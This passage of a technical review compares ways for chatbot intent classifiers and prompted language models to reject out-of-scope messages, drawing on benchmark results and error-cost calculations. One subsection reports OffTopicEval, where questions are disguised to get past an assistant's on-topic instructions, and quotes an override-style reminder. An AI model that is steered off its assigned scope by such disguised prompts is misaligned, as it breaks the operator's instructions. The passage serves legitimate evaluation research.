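Zheng and colleagues tested training on hard negatives with Chinese messages to Samsung's assistant, Bixby. AUROC rose from 88.4% to 98.5% for small talk and nonsense, but only from 72.7% to 73.8% for hidden intents that resembled the supported ones, which are the main reason for using hard negatives. In-scope accuracy stayed at about 91%. Lang and colleagues later used generated hard negatives as examples for a catch-all class, and accuracy on CLINC150 was 30.5% in the 25% setting, which suggests that they don't work well for training such a class.

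### Outliers written by language models

A language model can write new examples from a description alone. Some researchers have had ChatGPT write hard negatives for intent classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on content moderation. The supported texts were online comments, labelled toxic or not, and replies from AI systems, labelled harmful or not. Llama 3 70B wrote the outliers, and a smaller Llama model learned three labels, the two supported ones and a catch-all.

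The prompt for generating unsupported text close to the supported kind included real in-scope messages as examples. For distant text, the model first wrote a few examples of its own and then imitated them. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better).

| Supported text | Unsupported text | Threshold on top probability | Outliers written by Llama 3 | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
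| Online comments | ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset | 93% | 13% | 5% |
| AI replies, one type of harm | Replies with other types of harm, first set | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| AI replies, one type of harm | Replies with other types of harm, second set | 93% | 66% | 51% |

The written outliers worked as well as real ones for distant text, and much better than a threshold for nearby text, though they still let more nearby text through than real examples did. The hard cases can also lower accuracy on the supported labels. In the third row, it fell from 83.5% without outliers to 68.9% with written ones and 73.5% with real ones. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how similar the supported and unsupported replies are. They trained a separate classifier for each pairing, whereas a chatbot needs a single classifier that handles every message.

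Zaera and colleagues make out-of-scope examples from real customer messages instead of writing new ones. To train the language model that checks their classifier's predictions, they pair a message with three intents chosen at random from those that don't apply, and label the pair as out-of-scope. This keeps the text realistic, and the label is correct as long as no two intents overlap. However, three random intents are usually easy to rule out, whereas in use the language model sees the three that the classifier ranked most likely.

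## The case for a language model that can answer "none of these"

A catch-all class and hard negatives both teach a classifier what to reject by showing it examples. A developer can instead prompt a large language model with the supported intents and an extra option such as "fallback", and tell it to choose that option if none of the intents fits. The developer then doesn't need to collect training text for the catch-all.

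The main advantage of the "none of these" instruction is that it covers every unsupported message by definition. A generic class is trained on encyclopedia sentences, so it isn't specifically trained to catch a question about the limit on topping up an account. A language model can compare that question with "check balance", "lost card" and "transfer" and conclude that none of them fits. Its training text also used "balance" in many senses, so it should have little trouble with "What about my mental balance?" If the bank later writes a script for top-up limits, the developer adds one line to the prompt, and "none of these" no longer covers those questions.

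The drawback is that a list of names doesn't fully define the intents. "Check balance" may or may not include the balance on a credit card. A trained classifier learns such conventions from labelled messages, but a model that is given only the names has to guess.

### Putting the fallback in the prompt

Sali and Toraman (2025) tested this method on GPT-4o in *Navigating the Unknown*. They presented each intent as a "tool", a function that the model can call by name, and added another called "fallback". The model had to call a tool for every message, which kept its answers in the right format. Without such a constraint, a model can invent labels. *TRACER* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked to pick one of CLINC150's 150 intents, occasionally returned labels that weren't on the list, such as "pause_music".

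In the simplest version, GPT-4o saw only the names of the tools. In another, each tool's description also contained 10 or 45 example messages, and the prompt showed the model how to reject near misses. For a bot that can cancel a credit card, report a lost one and pay bills, the prompt assigned both "I want to cancel my account" and "I want to learn my credit card balance" to the fallback. These are hard negatives too, but only a handful are needed in the prompt.

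Sali and Toraman also built hybrids, in which a small trained classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it after seeing the intent's name and up to 45 of its training messages. They tried three prompts. In the balanced prompt, they ask for a neutral judgement, and in the strict one, they tell GPT-4o to look for subtle differences. In the contrastive one, they add messages from the classifier's second and third choices as examples of what doesn't belong.

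### Results with half the intents hidden

Sali and Toraman tested on six datasets, three public and three from live applications in banking, insurance and telecoms. They hid half the intents in each, so every out-of-scope message was a request in the bot's own domain. The baseline was the small classifier on its own, with a threshold of 0.9 on its top probability. The table gives the results for three of the datasets, averaged over three runs.

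| Method | BANKING77: in-scope F1 | BANKING77: out-of-scope recall | CLINC150: in-scope F1 | CLINC150: out-of-scope recall | Live banking data: in-scope F1 | Live banking data: out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 92.7 | 42.5 | 95.9 | 56.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 77.2 | 66.0 | 88.5 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 90.6 | 54.9 | 94.8 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 84.3 |
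| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 93.0 | 62.7 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 93.3 | 70.7 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Hybrid, strict prompt | 89.7 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 99.4 | 81.4 | 94.0 |

The in-scope F1 evidently counts only in-scope messages, because the baseline accepted more than half of BANKING77's out-of-scope messages and still scored 92.7.

The hybrids look best overall. On CLINC150, the balanced one caught 97% of the unseen intents, compared with 56% for the threshold baseline, with almost no loss on supported requests. On BANKING77, the strict prompt doubled the baseline's recall but lowered in-scope F1 by three points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the bot's traffic is out-of-scope. The baseline is easy to beat because Sali and Toraman fixed its threshold at 0.9 for every dataset. A higher threshold would have caught more unseen intents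 on BANKING77, but it would also have rejected more in-scope requests.

Using GPT-4o alone was less successful. Given only the intent names, it detected more messages from BANKING77's unseen intents than the baseline did, but its in-scope F1 was 15 points lower. Adding examples recovered most of the lost F1 but reduced out-of-scope recall from 66.0 to 54.9. The reported recall and F1 imply that about 78% of the messages it rejected without examples were out-of-scope, compared with about 92% with examples. Without examples, GPT-4o was probably rejecting supported requests when it couldn't interpret their intent names.

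A hybrid depends on the quality of its classifier. If the classifier proposes the wrong intent for a supported request, the language model can at best reject that intent, and the customer gets a fallback reply to a valid question. This may be why GPT-4o with ten examples per intent had a higher in-scope F1 than the hybrids on the live banking and insurance data, where the classifier had only 5 to 10 training messages per intent. But on the telecoms data, the balanced hybrid did better (83.1 against 78.0).

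Splitting the job this way helps weaker models more. With names only, Llama 3.1 70B caught 55.5% of the unseen intents on CLINC150 and GPT-4o caught 81.3%. In the balanced hybrid, they caught 95.1% and 96.8%. Newer models also do better at the unaided task. Sali and Toraman compare GPT-4o's out-of-scope F1 of 71.6 on BANKING77 with the 33.8 that an earlier study reported for GPT-3.5, although the prompts and the hidden intents differed.

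### A prompted model against a trained catch-all class

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with a trained catch-all class, testing Claude Haiku 4.5 and RoBERTa on CLINC150. Haiku received the list of intents and permission to answer "oos", but no examples. RoBERTa was trained on 100 messages per intent and a catch-all class of 250 out-of-scope queries. Those queries came from the same crowd workers as the test queries, so they were much better training data than encyclopedia sentences.

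| Measure | RoBERTa with a catch-all class | Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "oos" option |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope recall | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Out-of-scope F1 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Accuracy on all messages | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Median response time | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

Haiku got 10.8% of supported requests wrong, nearly three times RoBERTa's 4.0%, so Rodrigues and Vas are too generous in calling the in-scope accuracies comparable. The two models nearly tied across all messages because 1,000 of the 5,500 test messages were out-of-scope, and Haiku did better on those.

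Their paper also measures out-of-scope precision but leaves it out of the results table. It follows from recall $R$ and F1:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

For RoBERTa this is 0.730 × 0.581 / (1.162 − 0.730), or about 98%. For Haiku it is about 84%. RoBERTa wrongly rejected about a dozen of the 4,500 supported requests, and Haiku about 160. Haiku also gave the wrong supported intent to about 330 requests, so telling similar intents apart by their names was a larger problem for it than rejecting too much.

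Haiku may be too slow for some bots. One call in twenty took about 1.8 seconds or longer, while Rodrigues and Vas treat 500 ms as the limit for natural conversation. They put Haiku's cost at $0.25 per 1,000 messages.

On ATIS, the set of flight enquiries, Haiku got 84.1% right and RoBERTa 95.9%. Some ATIS labels combine two intents, such as flight and airfare, and Haiku often returned a plausible combination instead of the official one. This kind of failure seems to be common. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models in 24 published papers with Jev, the typed decision model. Jev did worse than the original method on 34 test sets, and for 18 of these they attributed the shortfall mainly to a labelling convention that isn't stated in the label's name.

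Haiku held up well against bad transcription. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 queries into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result. With the loudest noise, Haiku classified 92.5% correctly, compared with 80.0% for a classifier based on word counts. They didn't run RoBERTa on these transcripts.

### Swapping the list of intents

Rodrigues and Vas run a voice platform on which each customer's application has its own intents, so they also tested what happens when the list of intents changes. They split CLINC150's 150 intents into two imaginary applications of 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It got 96.8% right on the first application and 0% on the second. Haiku, which received the list for the application being tested, got 94.3% and 93.9%.

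RoBERTa was certain to score 0% on the second application, because its final layer has no outputs for that application's intents. If someone had labelled messages for the second application and retrained RoBERTa on them, it would presumably have scored about 97% there too. So the experiment shows that RoBERTa needs new training data for a new application, which is a considerable expense for a company that sets up a bot for every client and a small one for a bank whose intents change twice a year.

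A prompted language model avoids retraining even for small changes. If a bank drops its "transfer" script, a classifier with a generic class will keep assigning transfer requests to the old label until someone retrains it. If it is retrained without those messages, they become an unseen intent. With a language model, the developer deletes one line from the prompt, which makes the fallback the correct answer for transfer requests.

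### Newer decision models

Šuppa and Kopčan tested Jev, a much newer model than those above, on Sali and Toraman's CLINC150 test, which has 75 known intents and a 76th option for everything else. Jev scored 86.0 on macro-F1 over all classes, against 83.7 for GPT-4o with names only and 95.7 for the balanced hybrid. They had to rebuild the split, so the 2.3-point gap between Jev and GPT-4o may not be meaningful, but the hybrid's lead is too large to dismiss. Across all their test sets, Jev's median cost was $0.05 per 1,000 items, a fifth of Haiku's.

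They also ran their test sets through decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. These mostly performed about as well as Jev, usually either between a prompted language model and the paper's own trained method or below both. On 13 of the tasks where Jev fell short, fine-tuning an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 500 labelled examples plus a validation set closed a median of 97% of the gap to the original method.

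The new models' probabilities can also be hard to calibrate. Conformal short lists, from which the user picks an intent, only work if the right intent has a probability above zero nearly every time. On CLINC150, Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time, but Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the right intent got exactly zero on 1.8% of the calibration messages. The method allowed this for only 1%, so every list contained all the intents.

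### Calling the language model only when the classifier is unsure

Sali and Toraman's hybrids call a language model for every message, although most messages are easy. Zaera and colleagues call it only when their DistilBERT classifier seems uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the system tries to rebuild the message's vector from a learned set of typical training vectors. A large error means the message is unlike anything in training. If the error is above a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives the classifier's three most likely intents, with a description of each, and picks one or "out-of-scope". Otherwise the system uses the classifier's answer.

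Zaera and colleagues tried three thresholds and compared them with sending every message to Llama. The table gives F1 scores for HINT3's three chatbots and for the company's own messages, both with Llama as released and with Llama fine-tuned on about five messages per intent.

| Messages sent to Llama | HINT3 average: as released | HINT3 average: fine-tuned | Company's messages: as released | Company's messages: fine-tuned |
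|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.607 | 0.722 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| A moderate number | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| Many | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.850 |

With the fine-tuned model, sending many messages to Llama gave slightly better results than sending all of them. Sending only a few lowered the HINT3 average from 0.757 to 0.722 but made almost no difference on the company's own messages. Without fine-tuning, extra calls to Llama lowered F1 on the company's own bot from 0.831 to 0.748. Sending messages to a second model only helps if that model is better than the first, and a small language model that hasn't been trained on the company's messages may not be.

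Selective calling can't catch every out-of-scope message, because those that resemble supported requests never reach the language model. Depending on the threshold, between 70% and 96% of the out-of-scope messages to Curekart, a fitness supplement shop, reached it. At the lower end, the classifier gave the other 30% a supported intent with no second check. Messages that share keywords with supported requests and messages with unseen intents are the most likely to be missed, since their vectors tend to lie near the vectors of those requests.

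Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on some supported requests. When Llama checked everything, in-scope accuracy fell from 80.6% to 74.3% on the mattress company's bot and from 59.9% to 54.7% on the gaming bot, Powerplay11, though it rose from 76.8% to 85.6% on the company's own messages. Zaera and colleagues think a drop is more likely where the first classifier is poor. Their system was still more balanced than the earlier two-step method of Arora, Jain and Merugu, which recognised 95% of Powerplay11's out-of-scope messages but got only 41% of the supported ones right. The earlier method had the higher F1 there (0.739 against 0.710) because most of Powerplay11's test messages are out-of-scope.

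### Longer lists of intents

A language model has more wrong answers to choose from when a bot has 100 intents. Sali and Toraman hid 38 of CLINC150's intents from GPT-4o and varied how many of the others it was given. The table shows the share of messages from the hidden intents that GPT-4o recognised as out-of-scope.

| Supported intents | Names only | Ten examples per intent | Hybrid, balanced prompt |
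|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 87.4% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
| 74 | 82.1% | 86.8% | 96.6% |
| 112 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 94.9% |

Recall doesn't depend on the mix of messages, so the mix can't explain this fall. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since a longer list is more likely to include an intent close to the hidden request. The hybrid is less affected because GPT-4o is given only one proposed intent, or three with the contrastive prompt.

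Language models also have trouble choosing from long lists. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of them correct, and accuracy fell on every task as the list grew. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text to the prompt didn't have the same effect, so prompt length alone can't be the cause. With more options, the models' score for the correct one dropped while their scores for the wrong ones stayed fairly steady, and the models were more likely to choose options near the start of the list. Splitting the list into small groups, or asking several times with the options shuffled, recovered about 20 points of accuracy with 160 options. The tasks included medical diagnosis and question answering but no chatbot intents, and "none of these" was never the right answer.

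At industrial scale, a language model needs much more than the names and definitions of the intents to classify messages well. *REIC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Amazon's customer service, which has around a thousand intents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.23 with a definition of every intent in its prompt, 0.33 with twenty example messages added, and 0.42 when shown the labelled messages most similar to each new query. A RoBERTa model trained on some 52,000 messages had an F1 of 0.52. The best result, 0.57, came from a small language model that was fine-tuned and also given the retrieved messages.

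Shortening the list of intents for each message is therefore an obvious remedy, but its effect on rejection is less clear. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that shorter lists helped every language model it tested to detect out-of-scope messages. Sali and Toraman got mixed results when they kept only the five intents most similar to each message. Recall rose on all six datasets, by up to 12 points, when the prompt contained ten examples per intent, but fell on all six, by up to 8 points, when it contained only the intents' names. Without examples, the model may choose one of the five because its name seems close enough to the message.

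A short list can also leave out the right intent. The correct answer then becomes "none of these", and a customer with a supported request gets a fallback reply because of a retrieval error. A model without that option has to choose a wrong intent. *AdaMenu* (2026), which presents a method for building short lists for decision models, reports as a limitation that the method cannot reject a message or recover an option that the list omits.

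### Assistants told to stay on topic

Many companies now skip the list of intents and instead give a language model a description of its job, tell it to refuse everything else, and let it write the replies. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 imaginary assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each had a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) that listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and gave examples of refusals.

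The off-topic messages were 3,351 exam questions on academic subjects. Lei and colleagues also had a language model disguise each question as something the assistant might handle, without changing its meaning. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
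| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The large commercial models, now more than a year old, refused nearly all the ordinary off-topic questions. Smaller models were erratic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions, and GPT-4o mini turned away a third of the people it was supposed to help. How well an instruction to reject unrelated messages works evidently depends on the model, which is a reason to test the one a bot will use.

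The disguised questions resemble keyword-sharing messages because they use the assistant's vocabulary for another purpose. But they are deliberate attempts to get around the instructions, which an ordinary customer asking about mental balance is not trying to do, so the figures in the last column are probably too pessimistic for normal traffic.

Lei and colleagues also tried following each user message with a reminder that began "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98% of the relevant ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of relevant questions, up from 3%.

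## What each method costs users with supported requests

A chatbot that rejects more messages catches more of the out-of-scope ones, but it also turns away more customers it could have helped. Few researchers have measured this trade-off for several methods on the same data. The best-known comparison is still the one Larson and colleagues published with CLINC150 in 2019. Its classifiers are long out of date, but it tests a catch-all class, a threshold and a two-stage classifier on the same 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries.

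### Three methods on CLINC150

For the catch-all class, Larson and colleagues added a 151st label and trained it on 100 or 250 out-of-scope queries written by crowd workers, so it was not a generic class. For the threshold, they rejected a query if its top probability was too low.

The two-stage classifier first decides whether a query is in scope and, if it is, picks an intent. Its first stage had 15,000 in-scope training queries and only 250 out-of-scope ones. Larson and colleagues tried to reduce this imbalance by either cutting the in-scope queries to 1,000 or adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope ones.

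The table gives in-scope accuracy, then out-of-scope recall, for three of the seven classifiers. BERT had the highest in-scope accuracy throughout, followed by the MLP, a small neural network on top of a general-purpose sentence encoder. With a catch-all class, FastText, which averages vectors for words and short phrases, had the lowest in-scope accuracy of the seven.

| Method | BERT | MLP | FastText |
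|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all class, 100 examples | 96.9 / 40.3 | 93.5 / 47.4 | 89.0 / 9.7 |
| Catch-all class, 250 examples | 96.7 / 59.2 | 94.1 / 53.9 | 89.2 / 32.2 |
| Threshold | 96.2 / 52.3 | 93.4 / 49.1 | 88.6 / 28.3 |
| Two stages, fewer in-scope queries | 94.4 / 46.5 | 90.1 / 52.8 | 88.1 / 22.7 |
| Two stages, Wikipedia sentences added | 96.0 / 40.4 | 92.9 / 32.4 | 87.0 / 31.4 |

With a single-stage BERT, the choice of method barely affects supported requests but greatly affects out-of-scope ones. With 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100, BERT lost 0.2 points of in-scope accuracy, or about nine queries, and caught 189 more out-of-scope queries. Rasa with 250 examples had the highest out-of-scope recall in the comparison, 66.0%, but it got 9.1% of supported requests wrong, against 3.3% for BERT.

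The threshold also relied on out-of-scope data. Larson and colleagues chose the value that scored best on the validation set, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. That set contained 100 out-of-scope queries and 3,000 in-scope ones. With so few out-of-scope queries, a threshold that rejects almost nothing can still score well. This may explain why Rasa and a linear classifier based on word counts caught none of the out-of-scope test queries when the intents had uneven numbers of training queries. BERT's out-of-scope recall never fell below 52% with a threshold.

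The two-stage method fails on the most supported requests, because both classifiers must be right about each request. If each classifier is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, about 94% of supported requests reach the correct script.

Compared with cutting the in-scope data, adding the Wikipedia sentences raised in-scope accuracy for the two best classifiers but lowered their out-of-scope recall, from 46.5% to 40.4% for BERT and from 52.8% to 32.4% for the MLP. Larson and colleagues write that the sentences appear to help on both measures, but that is roughly true only of the weaker classifiers. Wikipedia supplied 98% of the out-of-scope examples in this version, so the first stage could do well in training by learning to recognize encyclopedia prose. BERT did better on both measures with the same 250 out-of-scope queries in an ordinary catch-all class.

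### Counting the errors

The best method depends on how many messages are out-of-scope. Suppose a bot receives 10,000 messages, 10% of them out-of-scope, and BERT performs as it did on CLINC150.

| BERT with | Supported requests handled wrongly (of 9,000) | Out-of-scope messages missed (of 1,000) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all class, 100 examples | 279 | 597 | 876 |
| Threshold | 342 | 477 | 819 |
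| Catch-all class, 250 examples | 297 | 408 | 705 |
| Two stages, Wikipedia sentences added | 360 | 596 | 956 |

Compared with the 100-example class, the threshold mishandles 63 more supported requests and catches 120 more out-of-scope messages, so it makes 57 fewer errors. With fewer out-of-scope messages, the class would win. Let $s$ be the out-of-scope share, $\Delta a$ the class's lead in in-scope accuracy and $\Delta r$ the threshold's lead in recall. The two make equally many errors when $(1-s)\,\Delta a = s\,\Delta r$, which gives a break-even share of

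$$s^{*} = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + \Delta r} = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 12.0} = 5.5\%$$

The class makes fewer errors than the threshold below this share and more above it. The 250-example class beats the threshold on both measures, so it makes fewer errors at any share.

I wouldn't take the 5.5% too literally, because the 0.7-point lead is only 32 queries out of 4,500, and retraining BERT could easily change it by that much. Larson and colleagues also repeated the test with half as many training queries per intent, where the formula gives 1.1%, and with uneven numbers per intent, where it gives 4.3%. All three figures are far below the out-of-scope shares of 42% to 72% that Arora and colleagues found in the first messages to three live bots.

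In the 2026 comparison by Rodrigues and Vas, RoBERTa with a catch-all class scored 6.8 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on in-scope accuracy and 27.5 points lower on out-of-scope recall. By the same formula, the two would make equally many errors if about 20% of messages were out-of-scope (6.8/34.3), which is close to the 18% in CLINC150's test set. RoBERTa would make about 5 fewer errors than Haiku per 100 messages if 5% were out-of-scope, and about 10 more if 50% were.

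### When a wrong action costs more than a needless fallback

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but a bot that blocks the wrong card does more harm than one that gives a needless fallback. Let a wrong action be $c$ times as harmful as a needless fallback.

A missed out-of-scope message leads to a wrong action, but an error on a supported request can be of either kind. Of the 6.8 points by which Haiku trailed RoBERTa on supported requests, 3.3 came from needless rejections and 3.5 from wrong intents. The break-even share becomes

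$$s^{*} = \frac{3.3 + 3.5c}{3.3 + 3.5c + 27.5c}$$

With $c = 1$, the share is 20%, as before. With $c = 5$ it falls to 13%, so Haiku becomes the better choice for more bots. The share never falls below about 11%, however high $c$ goes, because Haiku also takes more wrong actions than RoBERTa on supported requests. A bank whose customers nearly always ask for something the bot supports would do better with RoBERTa even if it cared only about wrong actions.

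The break-even share can also move the other way. A needless fallback may be the more expensive mistake if each fallback transfers the customer to a paid agent and the typical wrong action only displays a balance. With $c = 0.5$, the break-even share is 27%.

Larson and colleagues don't report how BERT's in-scope errors divide between the two kinds. If the threshold's 0.7 points of extra errors were all needless fallbacks, $c = 5$ would lower its break-even share against the 100-example class from 5.5% to 1.2%. The threshold would then be the better choice for almost any real bot.

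### The size of the catch-all class

Larson and colleagues found that out-of-scope recall often rose when the classifiers had less in-scope training data, and concluded that a larger proportion of out-of-scope examples improves recall. With 50 queries per intent instead of 100, and still 100 out-of-scope queries, FastText's recall rose from 9.7% to 23.2%, while its in-scope accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. Rasa's recall rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, and its in-scope accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

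For BERT, the proportion of out-of-scope examples seems to matter much less than the examples themselves. The smaller dataset had twice as many out-of-scope examples as examples of each intent, and the version with 250 had a similar proportion, 2.5 times as many. BERT's recall was 40.9% with the smaller dataset and 59.2% with the 250 examples. BERT gained almost nothing from the proportion and a great deal from the 150 new queries, whereas FastText got more than half of its total gain from the proportion alone. A developer who uses a pre-trained encoder should therefore probably collect new out-of-scope messages before rebalancing the old ones.

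Even 250 examples were only 1.6% of the training data, well below the 10% that Microsoft used to recommend for LUIS. In *Training a Chatbot with Microsoft LUIS*, Ruane, Young and Ventresque (2020) tested how imbalanced training data affects LUIS. One of their bots answered technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. It had 162 training messages, including 57 for software recommendations and 8 for the None intent. They tested it on five new messages per intent, and LUIS assigned all five None messages to software recommendations, along with three supported requests.

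Ruane and colleagues describe this None intent as having the recommended number of examples, but 8 out of 162 is 5%, half the recommended share. After they balanced the intents, the precision of the software intent rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, so imbalance was at most part of the problem.

Ruane and colleagues enlarged one intent to 100 training messages in a bot with seven supported intents of 15 messages each. That intent's precision fell to 0.31. With five test messages per intent, this means the classifier wrongly assigned it about 11 messages from other intents. The classifier might also assign supported requests to a catch-all class of that size, though they didn't test one. Their test set is so small that one message changes an intent's recall by 20 points.

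*MIntRec2.0* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 15,040 utterances from three television comedies. Of these, 5,736 are out-of-scope and the rest fall into 30 intents, such as "complain" and "invite", so the out-of-scope group is about 18 times as large as the average intent. A BERT classifier trained to spread its probability evenly over the intents on out-of-scope examples got 60% of the in-scope utterances right. When the same examples formed a 31st class instead, it got 44% right, and its out-of-scope F1 was only about 3 points higher.

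The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 60% doesn't seem to account for in-scope utterances that the system would then reject by threshold, while an in-scope utterance assigned to the 31st class counts as an error. Sitcom dialogue is also harder to sort into intents than customer requests. Still, when one class holds 38% of the data, a classifier is strongly biased toward choosing it for ambiguous utterances.

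Developers who need a large out-of-scope class can reduce the classifier's bias toward it by weighting the training loss. In DROID, Rashwan and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a weight for its class to offset the imbalance between the out-of-scope class and the intents. If the out-of-scope class has ten times as many examples as an intent, giving its examples one tenth the weight would give both classes the same total influence on training. The classifier still trains on the full variety of out-of-scope text.

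### Thresholds set on messages the classifier has already seen

A threshold doesn't require developers to choose a class size, but it can reject nearly every supported request if they set it on the wrong messages. In *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) compared two ways of setting a threshold. Both chose the value with the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on validation data. The first reused the in-scope validation messages that had already been used to tune the classifier. The second set aside a third of those messages for choosing the threshold only.

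The table gives in-scope F1 for RoBERTa on the test that combines 50 known BANKING77 intents with both unseen intents and out-of-domain messages.

| Score | Threshold set on reused messages | Threshold set on messages kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.4 | 79.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 6.0 | 79.9 |

An F1 of 6 means the bot rejected almost every supported request. This failure did not show up in AUROC, which was about 93.5% for cosine similarity in both cases. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had overfitted slightly to the reused messages, so they appeared closer to the intents than new requests would.

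For cosine similarity, the cause may be simpler. The score is a message's similarity to the closest message in the validation set, so a validation message would match itself perfectly. A threshold set on such scores would be far too strict for users' messages. Fixing this requires setting aside only a third of the in-scope validation data, although the method still needs out-of-scope messages to choose the threshold.

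Calibrating on in-scope messages alone avoids that need but doesn't hit its target exactly. Li and colleagues aimed to reject about 5% of supported messages with their linear gate, but the actual rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.6% across five datasets.

### Supported requests in unfamiliar wording

Developers usually test a bot on messages from the same source as its training data, but real customers may phrase the same requests quite differently. This is called covariate shift. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, measured how it affects rejection. They took intents that appear in several public datasets, such as setting an alarm, trained classifiers on messages from one dataset, and tested them on messages from the others.

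CLINC14-COV has 14 intents from CLINC150, with 100 training messages each. One test uses 420 more CLINC150 messages for these intents, and the other replaces them with 420 from different datasets. Both tests use the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries. HWU12-COV is built the same way from 12 intents in a collection of home assistant requests, and has about 5,000 training messages.

The table gives in-scope F1 for BERT, averaged over ten runs. ODIST is a method that trains a catch-all class on artificial out-of-scope examples.

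| Method | CLINC14-COV: familiar wording | CLINC14-COV: new wording | HWU12-COV: familiar wording | HWU12-COV: new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on top probability | 88.2 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 80.7 |
| Threshold on Mahalanobis distance | 92.1 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| Per-intent boundaries | 88.7 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| ODIST | 90.1 | 71.0 | 90.1 | 83.1 |
| Catch-all class with mixtures and open-domain sentences | 92.2 | 57.6 | 93.7 | 80.1 |

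Every method did worse on new wording, and the catch-all class of Zhan and colleagues fell from the top of the CLINC14-COV ranking to the bottom. Its accuracy over all 1,420 messages dropped from 95.7% to 83.2%, or about 178 more errors. Since the out-of-scope queries hadn't changed, essentially all of these errors must be on supported requests, and they amount to some 42% of the 420 supported requests. The Mahalanobis threshold made about 118 more errors on supported requests, or 28%.

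Khosla and Gangadharaiah conclude that methods with a catch-all class tend to degrade more than thresholds do. Their results support this only for Zhan and colleagues' method. ODIST also trains a catch-all class, but its in-scope F1 fell by 19 points on CLINC14-COV, slightly less than the drop with the Mahalanobis threshold.

The mixtures are probably the cause. Training on them makes the classifier treat the space between intents as out-of-scope, and an unusually worded request may fall there. If "check balance" is centred on (0, 0) and a mixture at (3, 0) counts as out-of-scope, a customer whose balance question falls at (2.5, 0) will probably get a fallback. A boundary that fits the training messages tightly catches more unsupported requests, but it is also more likely to reject supported requests from customers who don't write like the people who produced the training data.

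One Mahalanobis run suggests that the method fails by rejecting supported requests rather than by choosing the wrong intent. The classifier got 2 of the 30 reworded "date" requests wrong when it could not reject messages, and 24 wrong with a rejection threshold. This example probably exaggerates the problem, because the replacement messages came from a broader intent that covers times as well as dates. A bot that supports only questions about the date would be right to reject a question about the time.

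Other rejections are harder to justify. The Mahalanobis threshold rejected the alarm request "can you wake me up at noon" and the restaurant booking "book a table at a fried chicken restaurant". For another intent, it accepted "My card was not accepted" but rejected "Why was my Payment declined", and Khosla and Gangadharaiah note that the rejected messages for this intent consistently leave out the word "card". Relying on keywords can make a classifier reject supported messages that lack them, as well as accept out-of-scope messages that contain them.

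The drop was smaller with only five training messages per intent. On HWU12-COV, the Mahalanobis threshold had an in-scope F1 of 73.1 on both tests. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that classifiers with little data may be more robust because they don't overfit. But with the full training data, the same threshold reached 84.3 on new wording, so collecting fewer messages would be a poor way to protect customers.

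The SCOPE gate of Li and colleagues had the same weakness. It rejected every reworded banking request when it used the Mahalanobis distance, and two other distance scores on the same layer did only slightly better.

| Score | Reworded supported requests rejected | Messages from unseen intents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training messages | 73% | 9% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation (PCA) | 89% | 12% |

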